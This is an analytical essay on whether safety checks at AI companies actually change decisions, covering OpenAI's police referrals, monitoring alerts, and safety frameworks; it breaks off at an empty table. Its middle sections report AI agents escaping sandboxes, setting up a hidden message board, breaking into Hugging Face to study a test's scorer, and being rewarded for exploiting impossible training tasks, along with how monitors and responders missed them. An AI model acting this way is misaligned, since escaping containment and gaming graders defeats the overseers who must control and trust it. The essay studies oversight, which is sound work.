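In late February, after Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned its executives to Ottawa, OpenAI wrote to him that it had made its criteria for referral more flexible. A user might now qualify without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts would help with difficult cases. OpenAI also wrote that under the new protocol it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

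In that last statement, OpenAI in effect applies the counterfactual test, saying that the same posts would have led to a different action under a different threshold. But it wrote this after a shooting, when no one there could plausibly have answered otherwise. A better test would be for reviewers to apply the new criteria to a batch of old cases without knowing the outcomes, and count how many they would refer.

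BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Solomon said OpenAI would go back over previously flagged cases and report any that met the new standard. The company did not specifically confirm this. Without such a review, the lower threshold would not affect people whom OpenAI had already reviewed and banned. OpenAI also did not answer when Global News asked exactly when it had changed the criteria. If the change came before February, OpenAI already had the June account on file when the account would have qualified for referral under the new rules.

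### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia and the Tumbler Ridge school district sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists claims including negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". The plaintiffs want compensation, including the cost of a new secondary school, and an order to prevent a repetition. Earlier that month, survivors and witnesses had announced another 30 suits. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for those suits, saying it had walked out of mediation.

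The province's central assertion is that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", the RCMP being Canada's national police. A call could have prevented it, but whether it would have depends on what officers did with a report about violent chats eight months before the attack. A referral is another safety check, and police might also have recorded the risk without acting on it. Provincial officials have asked to see the chats, which would help in judging how alarming such a report would have looked, but OpenAI has refused.

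### Binding on which action?

The check on the Tumbler Ridge account was binding by the definition used so far. The flag led employees to review the posts, and they then banned the account. If the posts had been harmless, the account would presumably have stayed open. But the check had no effect on whether the police heard about the account's owner.

Calling a check binding therefore says little unless the action is named. A ban can stop someone from using ChatGPT to plan violence and protect OpenAI from hosting the planning, but it doesn't take away a weapon or warn a school. It also may not keep the person off ChatGPT. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the shooter turned out to have a second account. A ban also prevents OpenAI from learning more by monitoring the banned account.

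In the Raine case, if OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT's replies changed more than 100 times. The complaint is about other actions that could have protected Adam, such as ending the conversations or bringing in another person. Anyone judging a check should therefore start from the harm, identify which actions could have prevented it, and then ask whether the check's result could have triggered any of them. A company that starts from the check will nearly always find some action that the check changed.

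### The cost of acting on every flag

If OpenAI had alerted someone about every flagged conversation, it would have exposed the private thoughts of many people who were in no danger. Geist argues for more transparency from AI companies rather than wider police reporting. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some would stop if they expected a visit from the police. A police force that receives thousands of false reports will also soon give each one very little attention.

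How many false reports there would be depends on how rare the danger is. OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 people in every million. Call this share p. Suppose the software catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else. The share of flags that are correct, which engineers call precision, is then

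precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The error rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how much they matter:

| Share of real cases caught | Share of other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags per million users | False flags per million users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.8% | 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,997 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 750 | 100 | 88% |

Software that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users still produces seven false alarms for each real one, because ordinary users far outnumber people in danger. Edelson PC says OpenAI's documentation gives up to 99.8% accuracy for detecting self-harm content, and the second setting uses that figure. Even if the software were that accurate in classifying whole users, most of its flags would be wrong. In the third setting, a much larger share of flags are correct, but the software misses half the people in danger.

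In February 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. At that scale the first setting would flag about 10.2 million users a week. An employee who reads 200 cases a day can review 1,000 in a working week, so OpenAI would need about 10,000 reviewers for this category alone.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change such figures substantially, and it accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases. Many people who show these signs will never attempt suicide, so even a correct flag does not reliably predict an attempt.

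Planned attacks must be far rarer. If one user in a million were planning one, the first setting would give about 11,000 false alarms for each real attacker. No police force could investigate that many, so the objection to acting on every flag is right for planned attacks.

This objection is much weaker against acting on only some flags, or against actions that do little harm when a flag is wrong. Suppose that a share q of flags are correct, that acting on a correct flag does good B, and that acting on a false one does harm C. Acting is then worthwhile on average when qB is greater than (1 − q)C. At a precision of 12%, the good done in a real case has to be at least 7.4 times the harm done in a false one. Offering a crisis line or a more careful model passes that test easily, since the harm in a false case is a slower answer and some annoyance. Sending the police to someone's home may well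 fail it. A sensible system would set a separate threshold for each action, with higher thresholds for actions that do more harm when the flag is wrong.

Flags can also accumulate, but a simple count of them can mislead. The Raines' lawyers allege that Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April 2025. If each chat were a single message, software that wrongly flagged 1% of messages would produce about 21 false flags a week, close to the weekly number the lawyers report. They also allege that Adam had mentioned suicide 213 times, so his flags were evidently not false alarms. But only a person, or a system that read whole conversations, could have told the difference.

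The base-rate argument excuses less in the Tumbler Ridge case than it might seem to. By the time OpenAI decided against calling the police, software had flagged the account and about a dozen employees had read its posts. The laborious sorting was done, and the company only had to decide whether to make a single report. A policy of referring every such case could still overwhelm the police if thousands of accounts a week reached that stage. Global News reported that OpenAI's February commitments to Canada included transparency about its reports to law enforcement. To be useful, the published figures would have to cover the accounts that employees read and decided not to refer, as well as those they referred.

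## The monitoring alerts before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI monitors its own models as well as its users. In 2026, its staff had several warnings that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software) were evading their restrictions. In July, agents taking a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into parts of both OpenAI's research systems and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

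The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The company switched off several safeguards that its customers' models have, to find the limit of what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release review would have examined it.

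### Four warnings in eight weeks

The technical report that OpenAI published in August dates the warnings and describes the responses:

| Warning | Who received it | What they could do | What they did | What leaders knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: agents were reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team | Not stated | No known stop | Leaders of the July response were unaware of the problem's significance |
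| 27 June: alert about suspicious network activity | On-call responders | Investigate and advise; their power to stop a run is unclear | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that stopping was not required | As above |
| 5 July: alert after an outage | Incident responders | Take systems offline and revoke access | Took the affected system offline; evaluations resumed on 7 July | They knew of the outage and a break-in, but not the agents' message board |
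| 19 July: alert about unusual account activity | Security responders | Stop evaluations | Began stopping them about five and a half hours later | Executives received regular reports |

OpenAI has not said which team noticed the problem in May, whom it told or whether it could have halted the agents' work. The delay may have done more harm than it would with ordinary software, because the models were still learning. The research model was in training while its agents had unintended internet access and an improvised message board. Staff cleared the board in early July without realising its importance, and the agents built another within days.

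The on-call responders in June discovered the message board. They probably had some power to act on it, since Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes an incident plan under which response teams could take steps to contain a problem. But OpenAI says only that they "advised" against a stop, without giving their reasons or naming who made the final decision. The company has since promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, which suggests this had been unclear.

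The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't notice it. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. An alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, staff investigating that alert first found evidence that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Paganini's *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (2026), a summary on the website Security Affairs, Reuters found that by then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI knew about it.

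OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, but no outsider has published a review of why they didn't. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers 7 to 13 July. Its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training.

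### Did staff act only when work stopped?

OpenAI's staff seem to have acted when agents disrupted the company's work, but not when the agents only posed a risk. The evaluation continued after the June alert, but staff took the affected system offline within a day of the July outage, which stopped work.

But staff also had much stronger evidence on 5 July. They had found an intruder with administrator rights, and most security teams would act on that with or without an outage. The intrusion began on 26 June, the day before the earlier alert, so investigating that alert more deeply might have uncovered it. Responders instead found it while restoring the service, so the outage probably mattered mostly because it made them look closely.

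The response on 19 July also counts against the simple reading, because staff began stopping evaluations without an outage to prompt them. So does OpenAI's treatment of a different internal model, which had already disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that OpenAI took that model away from its own staff after it repeatedly evaded restrictions. An OpenAI employee quoted there says that this hindered the company's internal work. Before putting the model back into use, OpenAI replayed some situations where it had misbehaved and found that new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions.

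The four alerts better fit a narrower reading, in which staff acted when they had evidence of damage to OpenAI's systems but not when agents had only crossed a boundary. That mistake would have been easy to make during ExploitGym, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe for weaknesses. A responder who traced odd network traffic to the test might well have thought the test was working normally. The model withdrawn from staff was doing ordinary office and research tasks, where the same behaviour would have stood out. Four alerts are too few to settle whether this reading is right, especially without the responders' account of their reasons.

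The decision to resume on 7 July may have mattered more than the decision not to stop on 27 June, because ending the June run alone wouldn't have prevented a new one in July. Staff had repaired the flaws they knew about, but the agents used a different weakness to get back on the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July. Someone would have had to see the agents' persistent search for a way out as the problem to justify keeping the evaluations closed. The May and June observations pointed to that problem, but the leaders handling the outage didn't have them or didn't grasp what they meant.

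### What the training rewarded

The alerts flagged an agent's escape from its sandbox as a danger, but OpenAI sometimes rewarded such escapes in training. Some reinforcement learning tasks were impossible as set because a tool had failed or the agent lacked something it needed. Agents could still produce the right result by exploiting their surroundings, and the scoring program rewarded them for that result.

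One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. When OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that this kind of probing had become more common during the run.

Alerts alone could not reverse the trend, as we can see from an example with invented numbers. Suppose a task has no legitimate solution, so an agent that stays within bounds always scores 0. An agent that probes the surrounding system finds an unintended solution in 5% of attempts and scores 1 each time, averaging 0.05. Training will favour probing however many alerts reach the security team, because the alerts don't affect the score. If the agent instead lost k points whenever a monitor caught it, and the monitor caught half of all attempts, the average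 score from probing would fall below 0 once k exceeded 0.1.

OpenAI plans to add rewards that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. It would need a monitor that is not used in training to tell whether agents had stopped probing or had only learned to avoid detection. The same is true of the tests for GPT-6.1 Astra's successors.

Impossible tasks had a similar effect in the July evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

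The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores. The evidence was available for people to find, and OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to evade human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders.

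The training's role in the breach is uncertain. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed. It measured the rise in probing afterwards, using monitors it had improved for that purpose. The missing safeguards also mattered. In later experiments, agents given the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products broke into other systems less than a hundredth as often as agents without them.

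### The employees' emails

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives in writing, months before the breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the article, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed.

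This warning reached people with the power to act. OpenAI's account emphasises what the leaders of the July response didn't know, and they may have been unaware of the message board. But if the Times is right, senior executives had already heard that monitoring was too thin to rely on, and they weighed the complaint against the release schedule. The word "ignored" in the headline is slightly inaccurate, since the executives replied, and their reply shows that the schedule decided the matter.

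The reporters saw the messages, but the account of what happened next comes from employees who spoke anonymously. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said it was still improving its practices but recognised "a need to move faster". In the published reply, he doesn't address what the executives wrote.

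California made the same complaint when it sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, and Altman said three days later that the attack had forced a pause in training. A broader slowdown followed on 18 August, when the company announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs would stay paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

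The technical report, published eight days later, changed what responders should do when they are unsure. A monitor now reads the agents' actions and their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

In June, the evaluation kept running unless someone made a case for stopping it. The new rule is to stop by default after an alert and continue only if someone can show that the alert is false. The earlier comparison of harms for flagged conversations supports this change. If a missed break-in does 50 times as much harm as a needless pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 2%. A responder who asks whether a stop is "required" will probably wait for much stronger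 evidence.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the team had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. A better test of the new rule came on 20 September, when a research model in training found a way to contact an outside chatbot. Teknófilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* gives the times from OpenAI's log. The first outside reply arrived at 9:50, the monitor raised a top-priority alert at 10:02, and an employee acknowledged it at 10:05.

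The automatic shutdown that should have followed didn't work, and staff were confused about whether the run was supposed to stop. Someone ended it by hand at 12:34, although under the 30-minute rule it should have ended by about 10:35. OpenAI had improved its detection a good deal since May, but its staff still lacked a reliable way to stop a run after an alert.

OpenAI acted much more firmly after the incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had tested its repairs. It also abandoned the run involved. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, without live internet access.

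In late May, a team had also seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet, but no known pause followed. The September incident caused no outage and no reported damage, so the pause that followed it is the best evidence that OpenAI had begun to act on risk alone. However, that pause came two months after a public scandal, while regulators and journalists were watching. It is harder to say whether staff would make the same decision without that pressure.

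### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job receives an identification number, and before a model produces any output for that job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests.

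The design corrects two weaknesses of the September shutdown. It doesn't depend on each research team's code to stop itself, and it is "fail-closed", meaning that every request is refused if Control Room breaks down. By contrast, Jarmak's bug-reproduction hook let changes through when a component was missing.

The 35 seconds are counted from when Control Room receives an order. On 20 September, the alert came 12 minutes after the first outside reply, and the run continued for another 152 minutes. Control Room could have prevented most of those 152 minutes if someone had promptly ordered a stop. On 27 June, Control Room would have made no difference, because the responders advised against a stop.

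OpenAI has partly dealt with this by letting software stop training jobs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a second model monitors each frontier model in training and can trigger Control Room to end the job. This avoids the delay when a tired employee hesitates at night, but researchers will lose work whenever the monitor is wrong, and they may then press for a less sensitive setting. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate its decision-change rate.

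### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI also added checks earlier in a model's life. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in force during the incident, covered publicly released models but internal ones only "in some cases". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which set out a policy in November, requires a model to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Reviews such as the one that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra came only before public release, and the review before staff use closes part of the gap they left.

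The move to staff use deserves its own review because employees can then connect the model to the wider internet, to Slack and to the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in the research stage and would not yet have reached this review. The relevant protections for them are the offline sandboxes, the monitors and a requirement that every research job involving agents have an approved safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

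The people who approve the safety cases act as a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and the requirement will restrain researchers only if those people sometimes refuse approval. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, describes as an aspiration safety cases that meet the standard used in aviation or nuclear power.

Some evidence may come from the four outside organisations that OpenAI engaged in November to assess its safeguards. ITPro reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will see flagged behaviour and records of how OpenAI intervened. Those records could show how many alerts led to a stop and how many, like the one on 27 June, ended with advice to carry on.

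## Risk thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI wrote its own requirement for safety cases and can withdraw it. AI developers also write their own safety frameworks and can withdraw them. These frameworks set out how a developer will handle its gravest risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By early 2026 another 11 companies had one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI.

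The frameworks rely on if-then rules. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, the company must add a specified safeguard or stop until it has one. This is the threshold rule described earlier, except that the company can keep its preferred option by making it safer.

Whether a company has to add safeguards can depend on how its rule treats uncertainty. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 70 on a test of weapons knowledge. Its model scores 60, and the testers think the true score could be 15 points higher or lower. If the rule requires a safeguard only once the company has shown that the model is over the threshold, the company does nothing. If the rule requires a safeguard unless the company can rule that out, the company has to add one, because the true score could be 75. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 both acted on the second, more cautious reading.

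### Who tests, who decides and who can rewrite the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assign the main roles as follows:

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Measures the risk | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Internal teams |
| Advises | Other staff, and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group |
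| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management |
| Has a further say | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' risks | The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
| Rewrites the framework | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the Trust | OpenAI |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its board members. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee whose duties include deciding what the policy means when its wording is unclear.

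Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's staff test models against "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one, an internal governance body must accept a safety case before public release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company. Google DeepMind can revise the levels itself.

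None of the three companies gives an outsider a veto. The closest thing to a waiver in Anthropic's policy applies when the company argues that its model adds little to the risk rivals already pose. The board and the Trust must then give their approval, and Anthropic must explain the comparison in its Risk Report.

OpenAI's board committee has used its power at least twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested delays twice and had often asked for more data before a final review. The testimony shows that the committee's decisions on timing are binding. The quoted testimony doesn't include a count of the releases that went through unchanged, so how often the committee changes a decision is unknown. The advisory group's role is less certain,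 because OpenAI wrote in its November policy that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which makes the review sound optional.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could release a model with the basic ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds. Otherwise, the company had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place first. A model would reach one of these thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological or similar weapons.

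On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Classifiers now screened conversations in real time and blocked answers that would help with such weapons. Anthropic also tightened the protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model, partly by requiring a second person to authorise access to them.

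Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day as Claude Opus 4 and under the same policy, but with only the ASL-2 safeguards. Opus 4 got stronger safeguards because it had failed to clear the test. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as a release decision allows, and it clearly shows that the check determined which safeguards Anthropic used.

The ASL-3 threshold doesn't seem to have constrained the launch. Anthropic's (2026) public log of changes to the policy describes the ASL-3 safeguards the company was already planning in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. The threshold probably had most of its effect in those months, as a deadline. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the policy's successes. Even a critic such as thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with getting the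 safeguards built.

But Anthropic also changed the requirement shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, it amended a footnote on which thieves ASL-3 security had to resist. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic justified the revision by arguing that the danger came from many people getting an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the classifiers than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic revised the standard because the standard was wrong or because the company was about to miss it.

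### The "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of capability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, while one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. If a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

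A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capabilities if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* formally rated the model Critical, the first to receive that rating from the company. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

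In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls and let other work on the model continue. Eleven days later, some of Astra's training and testing met the controls, but a "significant number" of jobs were still waiting, with safety research first in line. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that staff couldn't proceed until their work met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

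That was the halt the framework called for if the new controls counted as the missing Critical standard, because work that met them could then continue. OpenAI announced those controls in the same post as the possible rating, so it wrote the standard and judged its own compliance with it at about the same time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 text, had already objected that it was very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough for High models, and that question matters more at the Critical level.

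The rating's effects are hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was responding to both and gave both as reasons for its two-week training pause in August. One change, though, clearly resulted from the rating. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. Because of the 7 August finding, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored work needs.

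The Financial Express article *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that OpenAI also planned to limit public access to the model's cyber abilities and judged the remaining risk of severe harm low enough for release. So the highest rating in the framework changed how OpenAI trained, monitored and released the model. It is still unknown whether any result would have kept Astra from the public altogether.

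OpenAI announced its August rewrite of the framework while staff were still assessing Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite with Astra's approach to the Critical threshold, the top of the framework's scale. The announced changes were stricter and required more evidence of safe behaviour during training, although their timing invites suspicion.

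The previous rewrite, in April 2025, partly did the opposite. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked, along with a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. A model that reached that threshold today would trigger no action under the framework. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, an explanation thezvi found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

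### Clauses about competitors

The 2025 rewrite also lets OpenAI change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

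Anthropic's clause goes back to its 2023 policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that policy's statement that the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training whenever Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic widened the exception in 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was merely on track to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

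On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy still commits the company to the ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what other companies do. Stronger measures, such as security that can resist most theft by foreign states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and tightens them in certain circumstances, whereas it used to start from strict ones and could loosen them if rivals did less.

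Anthropic must delay in two of these circumstances. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must match their level of protection.

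The first situation is unlikely to arise often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The second no longer applies once one competitor is careless. The policy therefore requires no delay in a close race with at least one careless company, which is when a pause would be most needed and most expensive. Anthropic adds, however, that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

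Anthropic has moved from a threshold towards a penalty, in terms of the rules described at the start. In its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it must explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. That amounts to comparing U with λR, without a published λ. The reports are an improvement in other respects. They also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and Williams and Freund knew of no other leading company that explained its decisions in this structured way. But Anthropic could conclude in a report that the risk is high and proceed anyway.

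### A threshold that is hard to define

The "highly capable" threshold has been difficult to define. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026. Under the current text, the threshold is met if AI systems could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and AI plausibly caused the doubling.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year must bring two years' worth of progress, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

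In November the evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the speedup. Anthropic's threshold is similar, but it covers all capabilities and uses an older baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly to the research. If AI was already helping a year ago, the increase over that baseline could be larger than METR's figure.

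The July revision also excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. If research would have slowed to half its usual pace and AI brought it back to normal, AI would not have crossed the threshold, even though it had doubled the pace. Anthropic argues that this wouldn't be the runaway acceleration it worries about. That is reasonable, but the company then has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, and honest analysts could differ widely on that estimate.

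Williams and Freund point out that the old policy made such judgements harder to trust. Crossing a threshold could bring very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. With less at stake, it should find it easier to be honest. But the same reasoning would justify weakening any rule that someone might be tempted to evade, and other fields usually address that temptation by having somebody else do the measuring.

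### Would stopping alone reduce the risk?

The companies argue that pausing alone could increase total risk. Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the old policy as tying the company to the mast.

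By this argument, a careful company lowers the total risk by stopping only if the risk it removes is greater than the risk added when rivals take over its customers and its safety research stops.

A pause may also persuade others. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have spurred action on the collective problem. Call the resulting reduction in risk s. Stopping is then worthwhile when r + s is greater than d, and in the example an s of 2 is enough to make it so. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the dispute depends on guesses about how rivals and governments would react. Anthropic conceded that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

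thezvi's main complaint is that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes future trust between laboratories and governments harder to build. Williams and Freund are milder. They already thought a pause was unlikely, and they prefer that the company back away from its promise openly rather than maintain one it would not have kept.

Anthropic could be right that stopping alone is futile, but the record supports the critics' view that the rule wasn't binding. The company removed the commitment to pause before it ever had to act on it, using the ordinary procedure for changing the policy. At most, the old rule required Anthropic to announce the change. The publicity in February showed that such an announcement has some value, but many readers of the policy thought the rule required much more.

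Later events weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI held back training in August and September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but that developers needed to slow down. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If rivals are three months behind, the delay gives up half of Anthropic's lead.

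*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. Its shares rose by about 7% at the opening and closed nearly 16% higher. One day's trading, less than two weeks after the company went public, is weak evidence about the cost of caution, but investors evidently did not see a short delay as a disaster.

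No threshold required this delay. Amodei described it as proactive and not a response to any incident, and Anthropic can end the delay whenever it is satisfied. The company will also wait 14 days on its own before it uses a newly trained model to research the next one, while Amodei proposes that the industry as a whole wait 60 to 90 days.

### Duties to publish and bans on release

If no company wants to stop alone, a law that covers them all is the obvious remedy. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked that government be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The laws now on the books mostly require companies to publish and report:

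| Law | Duties to publish or report | Limits on release |
|---|---|---|
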